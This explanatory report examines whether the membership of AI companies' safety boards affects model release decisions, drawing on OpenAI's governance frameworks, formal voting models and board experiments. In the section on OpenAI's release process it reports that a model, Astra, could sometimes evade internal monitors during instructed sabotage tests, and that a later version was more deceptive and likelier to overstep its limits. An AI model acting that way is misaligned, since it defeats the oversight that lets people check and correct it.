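# Does the makeup of AI lab safety boards change what they decide?

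## The bodies that oversee AI releases and what their makeup consists of

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, must decide before each launch whether a new model is safe enough to release. Employees do most of the work behind that decision, but the companies have also set up bodies outside management's chain of command to check management's plans. In this report, a safety board is any such body, whether it can stop the company or only advise it. A release decision is a decision to launch, delay, restrict or withdraw a model or product, including letting a company's own staff use a model that isn't yet available to outsiders.

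The makeup of a safety board may affect what it decides. A security researcher may see a danger in a test result that a retired banker would miss, and a director who owes the seat to the chief executive may find it hard to vote against them. But the decision may instead depend almost wholly on other things, such as the board's legal powers and what management chooses to tell it. In that case, any reasonable set of members would reach the same decision.

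### Four kinds of safety board

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect a board of directors, which sets broad strategy, monitors risk, and chooses and oversees the chief executive and other senior leaders. The board can also replace the chief executive. Directors usually work part-time, and many sit on several boards. In explaining its own governance, Anthropic points out that this arrangement ties directors closely to investors, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests but gives the public no way to make them do so.

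The full board can act as a safety board whenever a release comes before it. It has more power than anyone else in the company, but it has to divide its time between model launches, budgets, fundraising and senior appointments.

Boards hand some subjects, such as audits and pay, to committees, which are smaller groups of directors who follow one matter closely. OpenAI's committee for safety is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI (2025) said the SSC can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

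Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly. Its trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, but they do not vote on models. Anthropic expects its board to make the important decisions and does not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

An advisory council is a group of outsiders whose advice the company may decline. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a brief item for Bloomberg, that OpenAI planned a "Frontier Risk Council" that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams. Google and the police-equipment maker Axon had earlier set up their own councils, but neither lasted.

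These bodies are distinct from the staff committees that many AI companies run. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether a project should go ahead and under what conditions. Members of a staff committee are employees. They see the evidence sooner and understand the company better than directors do, but they advise managers who can reassign or dismiss them.

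### From safety tests to launch

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes fairly completely how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff first run automated tests on every frontier model due for outside release and on some systems that only employees will use. The testers compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from different parts of the company.

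The group then judges whether the model has reached a threshold in one of several dangerous fields, such as cybersecurity or biology. "High" capability means that the model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. "Critical" capability means that it opens a new route with no ready precedent. If the model has reached a threshold, staff must also write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and what risk would remain. Based on this evidence, the group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch.

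The staff group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The group cannot block a launch by failing to act, because the rules allow leadership to decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any question on which the group must take a position. Above management, the SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

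OpenAI put a model, Astra, through this process in the summer of 2026 and reported the results in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws. When experts tested it against a hardened browser, it found new flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, and said that it had held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while staff strengthened the protections. The company also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions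 to a small group of testers.

Astra launched on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the same day, lists many improvements but also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI balanced this with evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model.

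Somebody had to judge that this balance was good enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and there is no test score that defines what is sufficient. The makeup of a safety board could matter here, since two well-informed people can look at the same refusal rate and disagree about whether to launch. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive or a delegate made this judgement, and the SSC was entitled to review it. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions the committee or the board, so they don't show whether any director questioned the launch.

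Different kinds of safety board can get involved in a release at different stages. An advisory council is consulted early, if at all, when staff are weighing the tests and safeguards and want an outside opinion. A board committee usually gets involved late, when management has decided or is about to. The full board can reverse the decision, and its power to replace the chief executive also affects every later release. Trustees affect a launch only through directors they elected months or years earlier.

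OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, still refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment governance. It also adds a second board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework by August, so the order of the steps before a release, or who has authority over each one, may change.

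### What belongs to makeup and what does not

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a body that promotes ethical conduct, mainly by advising and monitoring the board of directors. It sets out five questions for a company to answer: what responsibilities the board should have, what its legal structure should be, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether they should bind the company, and what resources it needs. Apart from who sits on the board, these are roughly the factors an investigator has to hold constant to see the effect of membership.

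They advised companies to consider candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public reputation, and thought most boards would benefit from having technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Managers may take senior people more seriously, which matters most when a board can only advise. A controversial appointment can threaten the board's survival. The existing boards they surveyed had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include a wider range of people, but it has more trouble agreeing. One member's conflict of interest matters more on a small board. They favoured letting a board choose its own later members, and thought nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision.

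They also concluded that most of an ethics board's value depends on its members, and on whether those members are willing and able to pursue its mission. This nearly amounts to saying that makeup matters, but it rests on argument and a handful of cases. The three authors analyzed how each design choice could affect risk, but did not measure whether a different membership had ever led to a different decision.

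Testing the claim requires defining the features more exactly, especially independence, which can be formal or social. Formal independence, which a rulebook can define, means that the member has no job at the company and no material financial tie to it. Social independence means that the member has no friendship, shared past or debt for being appointed that would make it hard to oppose the chief executive. A member can easily be formally independent without being socially independent. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the SSC, was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend the company's launch party in 2015. A formal test of independence would not pick up this tie, though it is a weak one and nothing suggests that it has swayed a decision.

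Expertise also means little unless the field is specified. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's subjects include attacks on AI agents, the security of model files, bioweapons and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. A member who understands software exploits may not know how a distressed teenager will respond to a chatbot, and a clinician who does may not understand exploits. Technical AI safety, risk management, medicine, finance and law are therefore separate kinds of expertise, and evidence that one of them changes decisions is not evidence that the others do.

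Demographic diversity refers to differences in members' sex, race, nationality and similar characteristics. It may go along with differences in opinion or knowledge, but a board can have either kind of diversity without the other. A financial stake is what a member stands to gain or lose depending on how well the company does. It overlaps with formal independence, but an independent director can still have a stake because rulebooks commonly allow such directors to receive fees and shares for serving. Anthropic tried to remove its trustees' financial stake altogether.

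The power to appoint and remove members is harder to measure than a body's size, because it depends partly on the members and partly on who has authority over them. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors to one-year terms. Members of OpenAI's staff group also serve one-year terms, but the leadership they advise decides whether to reappoint them. A member who is thinking of objecting can therefore face quite different pressure in the two groups, despite equal terms.

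Everything about a safety board other than its makeup is part of its circumstances. The most important circumstance is binding authority, the legal power to stop or delay a release, which varies in strength. Schuett and his co-authors observed that a company that breaks a contract to follow a board's decisions would typically only owe compensation, whereas rights written into its charter or attached to a class of shares are usually enforceable. Boards also differ in their legal duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that directors of the new corporation may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Such a duty is part of a board's circumstances because it applies to whoever holds the seat.

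Rules for voting and meeting can change what a board decides even when its members stay the same. If delaying a launch takes a three-quarters vote, a cautious majority may lose, and a board that can meet only when the company calls it may not meet in an emergency. Outside members also depend heavily on what management sends them, and managers can leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. A board of excellent people might approve a dangerous model because of a misleading report, and it would be a mistake to blame that decision on the board's makeup.

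### When membership counts as a cause

Makeup therefore changed a decision only if other plausible members, with the same powers and information, would probably have decided otherwise. "Plausible" members are people whom the company might really have appointed. If nobody would ever have appointed a board of anti-AI campaigners, we learn little from knowing that it would have stopped a launch.

Suppose a four-person committee delays a model after testers find that it gives real help in making a pathogen. If almost any four candidates for those seats would also have delayed it, the committee affected the release but its makeup didn't. If most other possible combinations of members would have approved the model, the makeup changed the decision. Showing that makeup matters therefore requires more than showing that the committee had an effect.

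In this comparison, "the same information" means that members receive the same documents from management and have the same right to ask for others. An expert may still end up knowing more by asking for a test that a layperson would not think of, and that should count as an effect of membership.

Researchers can't rerun a real decision with a different board, so they mostly compare companies. These comparisons are subject to selection bias because companies choose their own directors. Suppose the founder of one AI developer worries a great deal about accidents, appoints three safety researchers to the board, and delays four launches out of ten. The founder of another worries less, appoints old colleagues, and delays one out of ten. The three extra delays may be due to the first founder's caution rather than the safety researchers, since that founder might have delayed the same four launches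 with any board. Selection bias can also make safety experts look harmful. If companies tend to appoint them after something has gone wrong, boards with experts will have worse records.

The best remedy is a natural experiment, in which a rule or event changes a board's membership for reasons unrelated to the company's situation. A typical example is a law that forces all listed firms to appoint more independent directors, whether or not they want them. This method works when there are hundreds of companies to compare. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and each has its own legal structure, so the evidence about them has to come largely from close study of individual decisions.

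That in turn requires knowing what members said and how they voted, which AI companies seldom disclose. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings are confidential. Without knowing whether the SSC has intervened, outsiders cannot assess whether other members would have acted differently.

A well-publicised delay does not necessarily show how the decision was made. In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier ones, and was more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping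 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision. These reports explain why the model looked unsafe, but not who, if anyone, had to be persuaded to delay it. The announcement would have been the same whether the chief executive accepted a staff recommendation at once or a committee privately insisted on the delay.

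Even full voting records would not show all of a board's influence, because managers can anticipate its objections. If they expect a particular member to object, they may add safeguards or hold a model back before any vote, and that member will have changed the decision without any recorded dissent. A committee that has never blocked a release may therefore have little influence over management, or management may have learned to address its objections in advance.

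## When one more member can change a vote: formal models

Economists and philosophers can use formal models to work out how replacing one board member would affect a decision. They specify what each member knows and wants and how votes determine the outcome, then swap one member and hold everything else fixed. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, but they help show what we would need to know about a board before expecting a new member to change its decisions.

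### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest such model in 1785. In it, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that members err independently, so one member's mistake gives no clue about how another will vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

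Suppose each member is right 70% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, even though the two added members are no more accurate than the first three.

The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a model can help someone write a working cyberattack. It is harder to apply to whether the remaining risk is worth accepting, because members who agree on all the facts may still disagree.

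New members also have to be about as accurate as the old ones. If a lone expert is right 90% of the time, and the company adds two people who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, because the newcomers can outvote the expert.

### When everyone reads the same briefing

Independence is the assumption that a safety board is most likely to violate. Its members mostly read the same documents, prepared by management, and a secret ballot doesn't change that. Dietrich and List (2004) analyze this problem in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. If the hair misleads one competent juror, it will probably mislead the others, and adding jurors doesn't add evidence. They proved that as a jury of competent readers grows, its chance of being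 right rises toward, but not above, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that management's briefing points to the right answer 75% of the time and that each member independently reads it correctly 90% of the time. One member alone is right 70% of the time, as before, but a majority of three is right 73.6% of the time and a majority of five 74.6%. No board of any size can exceed 75%. When the briefing is misleading, adding members makes the board less likely to be right, from 10% with one member to 2.8% with a majority of three and 0.9% with a majority of five. If the members simply adopt the briefing's conclusion, adding members makes no difference, and the board is right 75% of the time.

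Even a unanimous vote by a hundred members who read this briefing will be wrong one time in four if dangerous and safe models are equally common.

In these models, diversity means that members' judgements are less correlated, usually because they use different sources or reason in different ways. Two engineers who run different tests are diverse in this sense, even if their backgrounds are alike. A new member can raise the 75% ceiling only by bringing evidence that was not in the briefing.

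### Five members and a sceptic

The jury theorem concerns whether a group reaches the right decision. Another invented example illustrates the narrower question of whether one member can change the outcome. Five members review a release, and each objects with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If it takes three objections to stop the release, the board stops it 5.8% of the time. If the same five members vote under a rule that lets any one of them stop it, the board stops it 67.2% of the time, because the release goes ahead only when nobody objects.

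Replacing one member with a sceptic who objects with probability 0.8 raises the board's chance of stopping the release to 15.0% under the three-objection rule and to 91.8% under the one-objection rule.

The sceptic's effect depends on how often their vote is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. Under the three-objection rule, the sceptic is pivotal only when exactly two of the other four members object, which happens 15.4% of the time. Under the one-objection rule, the sceptic is pivotal only when nobody else objects, which happens 41.0% of the time. The sceptic is 60 percentage points more likely to object than the member who left. Multiplying those 60 points by the chance of being pivotal gives the total change in the probability of the outcome, which is 9.2 points under the three-objection rule and 24.6 points under the one-objection rule. This calculation works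 for any board, as long as the new member votes independently of the others.

Adding one sceptic to a board can therefore appear to have little effect, even when adding two or three would have a clear one. Under the three-objection rule, a second sceptic raises the board's chance of stopping the release from 15.0% to 34.6%, and a third raises it to 65.4%. Each sceptic adds more than the one before, because the more objectors the board already has, the more likely the next objection is to decide the vote.

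Suppose instead that the other four always vote together, perhaps because they are old friends of the chief executive, and that they object with probability 0.2. Under the three-objection rule, the bloc can stop a release without the sceptic, who can't stop one alone. The sceptic is therefore never pivotal, and the board stops the release 20% of the time whoever holds the fifth seat. Under the one-objection rule, the sceptic is more powerful than when the others vote independently, because the other four now share a single opinion and are less likely to stop the release themselves.

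| Board (invented figures) | Three objections stop the release | One objection stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary members, all voting independently | 5.8% | 67.2% |
| One sceptic and four ordinary members, all voting independently | 15.0% | 91.8% |
| One ordinary member and a bloc of four | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| One sceptic and a bloc of four | 20.0% | 84.0% |

All four members of the bloc could be formally independent, so counting the formally independent directors wouldn't show whether the sceptic's vote ever mattered.

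### Voting as if the vote will decide

The sceptic in this example stops safe models as readily as dangerous ones. A company would rather have members who object when they see a warning. The jury theorem assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests, but Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that thoughtful members might not. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, so a member should ask what must be true in that case. On a jury that has to be unanimous to convict, one vote to acquit matters only if everyone else votes to convict. If the others are voting on their own evidence, they have all seen signs of guilt, and a juror who saw a sign of innocence has reason to doubt that sign.

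The same reasoning can silence members of a safety board on which one objection stops a release. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and five members each run a separate test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. One member's test gives a warning. That member's objection will matter only if the other four stay quiet. If they are quiet because their tests came back clean, the chance that the model is dangerous is only 7.3%, so a member who would accept a 10% risk should let the release go ahead. But if the others reason the same way, they may be staying quiet despite a warning, which makes their silence weaker evidence that the model is safe. In the stable outcome, members sometimes object when their tests give a warning.

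How often members stay quiet depends on how much risk they will accept. If they would release any model that is more likely safe than dangerous, they withhold 58% of their warnings. The board then releases 17.8% of dangerous models, slightly more than the 16.3% under a majority vote, and blocks about three times as many safe models as a majority vote would. If members accept a risk of at most 10%, they withhold about 5% of warnings, and the board releases only 0.4% of dangerous models. Members who won't accept a 7.3% risk always speak up. The objection is therefore strongest against boards that consider wrongly delaying a safe launch as bad as allowing a dangerous one.

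It is also weaker if members talk before they vote, since a member who sees a warning can tell the others. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the analysis to juries whose members can communicate and to trials that can end without a verdict. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is in each juror's interest, and under those conditions a unanimity rule produces fewer errors than any other rule. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a large fraction of participants under a unanimity rule did vote as Feddersen and Pesendorfer described, choosing the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, though the decisions of whole groups fitted the theory less well.

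### What the chief executive will tell the board

In the models so far, nobody chooses how much the members know. On a real board, managers largely decide this, and they may tell one board more than another. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) analyses when a chief executive would do so.

The board in this model has two jobs. It advises the chief executive, who can ignore the advice, and it monitors, which here means trying to take the choice of project away from the chief executive. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values control for its own sake. The directors can apply their expertise only once they know which projects are feasible, and often only the chief executive knows that. A board is more independent in this model if its directors find it easier to oppose the chief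 executive, which is closer to social independence than to formal independence.

Shareholders first choose the board. The chief executive then decides whether to share information, and the board decides how hard to monitor. Informed directors monitor harder because they know what they would do if they gained control. Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice but raises the risk of being overruled, and this added risk grows in proportion to the board's independence.

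Suppose better advice is worth 4 points to the chief executive and losing control means a loss of 50 points. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the risk of losing control by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 2.5 points, so the chief executive shares it. With a board twice as independent, the risk rises by 10 percentage points and the expected loss is 5 points, so the chief executive withholds the information.

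Above a certain level of independence, then, the board learns nothing from the chief executive. Shareholders sometimes do best with a board at that cut-off, which is less willing to oppose the chief executive but better informed. Full independence is still best if the chief executive doesn't much mind losing control and would share information anyway. It can also be best if the chief executive minds so much that they would share information only with a very compliant board, provided the directors have a fair chance of learning the facts another way.

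Adams and Ferreira concluded that more independence won't improve oversight unless directors also get better access to information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a right to demand reports, but in this model a chief executive can still withhold information, because part-time directors may not know what they need and so can't easily punish its omission. It is harder to withhold test results from a director who knows which ones to ask for. Independence and technical expertise may therefore each improve oversight more when a board has both.

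The two economists also considered splitting the jobs between two boards, as some European countries do. The chief executive talks freely to a board that only advises, while a fully independent board monitors with less information. This works better than a single friendly board when the chief executive cares a great deal about control. By the same logic, managers at an AI company should be franker with an advisory council than with a committee that can halt a launch, but only if the council doesn't pass on what it hears.

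This is hard to check against real boards because outsiders can't see what a chief executive withholds. Adams (2009) used a large survey of directors and found that they differ in how they see their roles as advisers and monitors.

### Who knows what

*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv 2005; journal version 2008) gives outside directors some knowledge of their own. The board chooses the scale of a project, which could stand for how widely to release an AI model. The best scale is the sum of two numbers. Insiders, who work for the company, learn one through their jobs. Outsiders can learn the other, but only through effort that may fail. Profit falls with the square of the distance between the chosen scale and the best one, and insiders always want a scale that is too large by a fixed amount.

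The group that controls the board can make the decision or delegate it to the other group. Each group can also report what it knows, but neither reports it fully, because each wants to move the other's choice toward its own preference. Insiders will reveal at most a range that contains the number they know.

Outsiders who control the board must therefore choose between a biased decision and a poorly informed one. Suppose the insiders' number could be anything from 0 to 12, and the outsiders have failed to learn theirs. If insiders want a scale that is 2 too large, letting them decide costs 4 in lost profit. If the outsiders decide, using the vague report that insiders are willing to give, they can expect to lose 7, so they should delegate. If insiders want a scale that is 4 too large, delegation costs 16. Insiders would then report nothing useful, and outsiders who decided blind would lose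 12, so they should keep the decision. (These figures leave out the loss from not knowing the outsiders' number, which is the same either way.)

Shareholders do best with outsiders in control when insiders' and outsiders' information is about equally important, and with insiders in control when insiders' information is much more important. If the insiders' bias is very small, control should go to whichever group has the more important information. Gillette, Noe and Rebello's earlier model is more favorable to outsiders, who can help shareholders by holding a veto even when they know nothing, but it applies to companies whose average project would lose money.

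Adding outsiders doesn't always add knowledge, because members of larger groups make less effort to learn. Outsiders share what they learn, so one member's research matters only if none of the others has succeeded. The member is then pivotal in learning, just as a member can be pivotal in a vote. If each of the others succeeds with probability 0.3, a member's research matters 49% of the time in a group of three outsiders but only 12% of the time in a group of seven.

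Harris and Raviv applied a variant of the model to audit committees, assuming that insiders know everything the outsiders know and more. Outsiders who control the committee will defer to the insiders unless the insiders' bias outweighs the value of their information. When they defer, the accounts are as accurate as they would be if insiders were in control. A safety committee that relied wholly on the company's own test results would be in much the same position. Appointing more independent members would make no difference unless they knew something that managers didn't, or had reason to think the managers badly biased.

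The selection problem appears in this model too. Shareholders choose the number of outsiders to suit the company's circumstances, so that number can be correlated with profits without affecting them. This is why researchers such as Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas look for natural experiments.

### Agendas, obedience and persuasion

These models yield some testable predictions. A single new member should change more decisions on a board where one objection can stop a release than on one where stopping it takes a majority. A technical expert should matter most where they can get evidence that management hasn't supplied. Making a board more independent may achieve nothing, or even backfire, if the board learns only what the chief executive chooses to share.

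But all the models begin with a proposal already before the board. In a company, someone decides whether a release reaches the board and what happens after an objection. On the invented board where one objection is enough to stop a release, the sceptic's effect would fall from 24.6 percentage points to 9.8 if management submitted only half of its releases and obeyed four out of five objections, assuming the cases were otherwise alike. Management may also resubmit a release that the board has stopped. If the board with one sceptic and a three-objection rule judged the release afresh, its chance of stopping it both times would be 2.3%, compared with 15.0% for stopping it once.

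Formal votes can also have a drawback that most of these models do not include. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors that overruling a chief executive by a vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO". A director who wants to delay one launch but keep the chief executive may therefore complain in private and then vote for the launch.

Both models of company boards also define a good decision as one that serves shareholders. A safety board may have to weigh harm to people who own no shares. Managers are likely to care less about that harm than about profit, which strengthens the case for outside control but also gives them more reason to withhold information.

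Finally, members can change one another's minds. The sceptic facing a bloc of four never casts a deciding vote under the three-objection rule. But if the sceptic's arguments raised the bloc's chance of objecting from 20% to 40%, the board would stop twice as many releases.

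## Laboratory experiments with boards and small groups

In a laboratory, researchers can set up boards that have the same powers and information, change only who sits on them, and see whether their decisions differ. They assign participants to boards at random, which avoids the selection problem. But the participants are usually students playing for a few dollars, and their decisions don't put a career or company at risk.

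### Outsiders who know only what insiders tell them

The economists Gillette, Noe and Rebello ran the most direct test in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (2003). They had groups of seven students decide whether to accept a project. Most groups had three insiders, who knew the project's quality but earned more if the group accepted it, whether it was good or bad. The other four were outsiders, or "watchdogs", who didn't know the project's quality but earned the most if the group accepted good projects and rejected bad ones.

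Each round began with a discussion. The insiders then watched someone draw a chip from a bucket of 50 white chips (good projects) and 50 red chips (bad projects). They went back to the group and could say anything about the draw, true or false. Everyone then voted in secret. Insiders could vote yes or no, and outsiders could vote no or abstain. The project went ahead if yes votes outnumbered no votes, so three outsiders could block a project that all three insiders supported.

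An insider could expect at least 90 cents if the group accepted the project and at most 60 cents if it didn't. An outsider could expect 70 cents from accepting a good project, nothing from accepting a bad one, and 50 cents from rejecting either. An outsider who didn't know whether a project was good could therefore expect only 35 cents from accepting it, and should have voted no. If the insiders told the truth and the outsiders believed them, an outsider would average 60 cents, and the insiders would also earn more than if the outsiders blocked everything. But the insiders could earn still more by agreeing to call every project good, and outsiders who expected this would go back to blocking everything, so in theory the outsiders might either trust truthful insiders or block every project.

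In some versions the experimenters also punished disagreement. If any insider's vote didn't match the group's decision, there was a 20% chance that every insider would lose 35 cents. In the economists' model, this fine discourages a lone insider from voting against the others when they are being honest.

| Board of seven (2003 experiment) | Good projects accepted | Bad projects rejected |
|---|---|---|
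| Seven insiders, new groups each round | 17 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Three insiders and four outsiders, new groups each round | 18 of 18 | 12 of 12 |
| The same board without fines | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Three insiders and four outsiders, fixed groups | 6 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| The same board without fines | 7 of 8 | 11 of 12 |

The all-insider boards accepted every bad project. When outsiders had the majority and the groups changed after each round, the boards made the right decision all 50 times. The outsiders knew nothing the insiders didn't, so their whole effect came from their different interests and their power to block projects. In Harris and Raviv's model, by contrast, outsiders with no knowledge to add often do best to defer to the insiders.

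Removing the fines made little difference, but they were worth only 7 cents on average and fell on insiders. On a real board, an outside director who objects may lose their seat, a threat the experiment didn't test.

Safety boards deal with the same managers for years, so the fixed groups resemble them more closely. In four of the five fixed groups, the insiders tried to pass off the first bad project as good. Where this worked, the outsiders sometimes stopped believing the insiders and voted down good projects too. But most of these mistakes came from a single group, and all the results in the table come from only 91 students. Each student also voted repeatedly, so the rounds are not independent evidence.

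### Changing one seat or changing the rules

Gillette, Noe and Rebello compared four kinds of board in *Board structures around the world* (2008). They repeated the 2003 test of a board with four outsiders and three insiders, roughly tripling the payments. When groups changed each round, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

The researchers also tested a board with four insiders and three outsiders, which made the right decision in 61.7% of rounds. Its insiders always supported good projects, so its only mistakes were accepting bad ones, which it did for 23 out of 28. Giving one insider's seat to an outsider raised the share of right decisions to at least 93.3%, because it gave outsiders the majority. Boards with six outsiders and one insider did about as well as boards with four outsiders, so adding outsiders beyond a majority made little difference.

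The fourth board had two tiers, like the boards of many German companies. It had the same makeup as the insider-controlled board, four insiders and three outsiders, but the insiders met and voted first. If most of them voted for the project, one of them reported the vote to the outsiders and answered questions, and the outsiders could then reject the project by a majority. This board was right 80% of the time. Giving the outsiders a veto therefore raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over the insider-controlled board. Changing one seat on the insider-controlled board, under the same rules, raised it by about 32 points.

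The two-tier board was nearly as good at stopping bad projects as the boards with outsider majorities, but it often rejected good ones. The insiders had voted unanimously for the good projects in all but two rounds, so most of these rejections must have come from outsiders who didn't trust what they heard. In theory, the two-tier board and the outsider-majority board should have behaved alike. Gillette and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of voting and how members communicated. On the two-tier board, the outsiders heard from one representative after the insiders had decided, whereas on a single board everyone talked together before voting. A safety committee that first hears of a launch when management proposes it is more like the outsiders on a two-tier board than like members of a single board.

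How much harm this caution does depends on the stakes. In the experiment, an outsider gained 60 cents by accepting a good project instead of rejecting it and lost $1.20 by accepting a bad one, so accepting a project made sense only if it was at least two-thirds likely to be good. If a bad release could help someone make a pathogen, a board should require much more certainty than that, and rejecting some safe models as a result may be reasonable.

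Insiders probably appear more honest in these experiments than they would be on real boards. In theory, a lone insider facing six outsiders will lie if they are willing to believe it, so they should ignore the insider and reject everything. In the experiment, the lone insider voted against the bad project all 20 times. Gillette and colleagues noted that people in experiments often share information even against their own interests, and more so when they are in a weak position. They argued that professionals and students usually behave alike in such games, and that larger payments seldom change behaviour much if participants find the pay worth their time. That evidence doesn't extend to an executive who might lose a job or a multibillion-dollar funding round by being candid.

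Repeated dealings could make insiders either more or less honest. In the 2008 experiment, boards with insider majorities rejected significantly more bad projects when their members stayed together, and insiders always told the truth in the three fixed groups with outsider majorities. The opposite had happened in 2003. The economists suggested that small differences in the first few rounds can set the pattern for later rounds.

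### Outsiders with nothing to gain

The outsiders in these experiments had a financial reason to oppose bad projects. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Social norms for fairness and board voting behavior*, removed that incentive by paying independent directors the same amount whatever the board decided. A separate participant played the shareholder, whose earnings depended on the project. Insiders could still gain from a bad project at the shareholder's expense.

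The researchers first measured how strongly each participant cared about fairness, using a game in which a bystander can punish someone for dividing money unfairly. Participants who cared more about fairness were less likely to vote for a project as independent directors, especially if the insiders had a bad reputation. But they couldn't tell good projects from bad ones, so their objections helped the board when the project was bad and hurt it when the project was good.

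Insiders tended to vote yes regardless of the project's quality, and having fair-minded directors on the board did little to change that. Yin and colleagues thought this was because the directors differed too much in how strongly they valued fairness to bargain effectively with the insiders. Personal values therefore affected how directors voted, even when pay and information were equal. But the researchers measured these values rather than assigning them, so another trait correlated with fairness could explain the votes.

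Participants also found it easier to say no than real directors seem to. Ding, Lin and colleagues found that independent directors of Chinese listed companies dissented only about 0.27% of the time. Many of the proposals they voted on were presumably routine, but a director who votes no also has to keep working with the same people.

### Facts that only one member knows

Companies often recruit outside directors for their knowledge as well as their independence. That knowledge can improve a decision only if they raise it in discussion and the other members use it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) examined how often this happens.

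In one experiment, 228 students in groups of four chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while each rival had four strengths and four weaknesses. The remaining facts were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and read a selection of facts about the rivals that made them look better than they were. The four members of each of these groups still had all the facts between them and could have worked out that A was best. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

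When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were split among members, 18% did, although members could talk freely and had no reason to deceive one another.

Stasser and Titus proposed two reasons why groups overlook facts that only one member knows. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several members know has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, but a fact known to one will come up only 30% of the time. Facts known only to a safety board's lone security expert have the same disadvantage, even if everyone is willing to listen.

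Later experiments have repeated the result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on the facts all three already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

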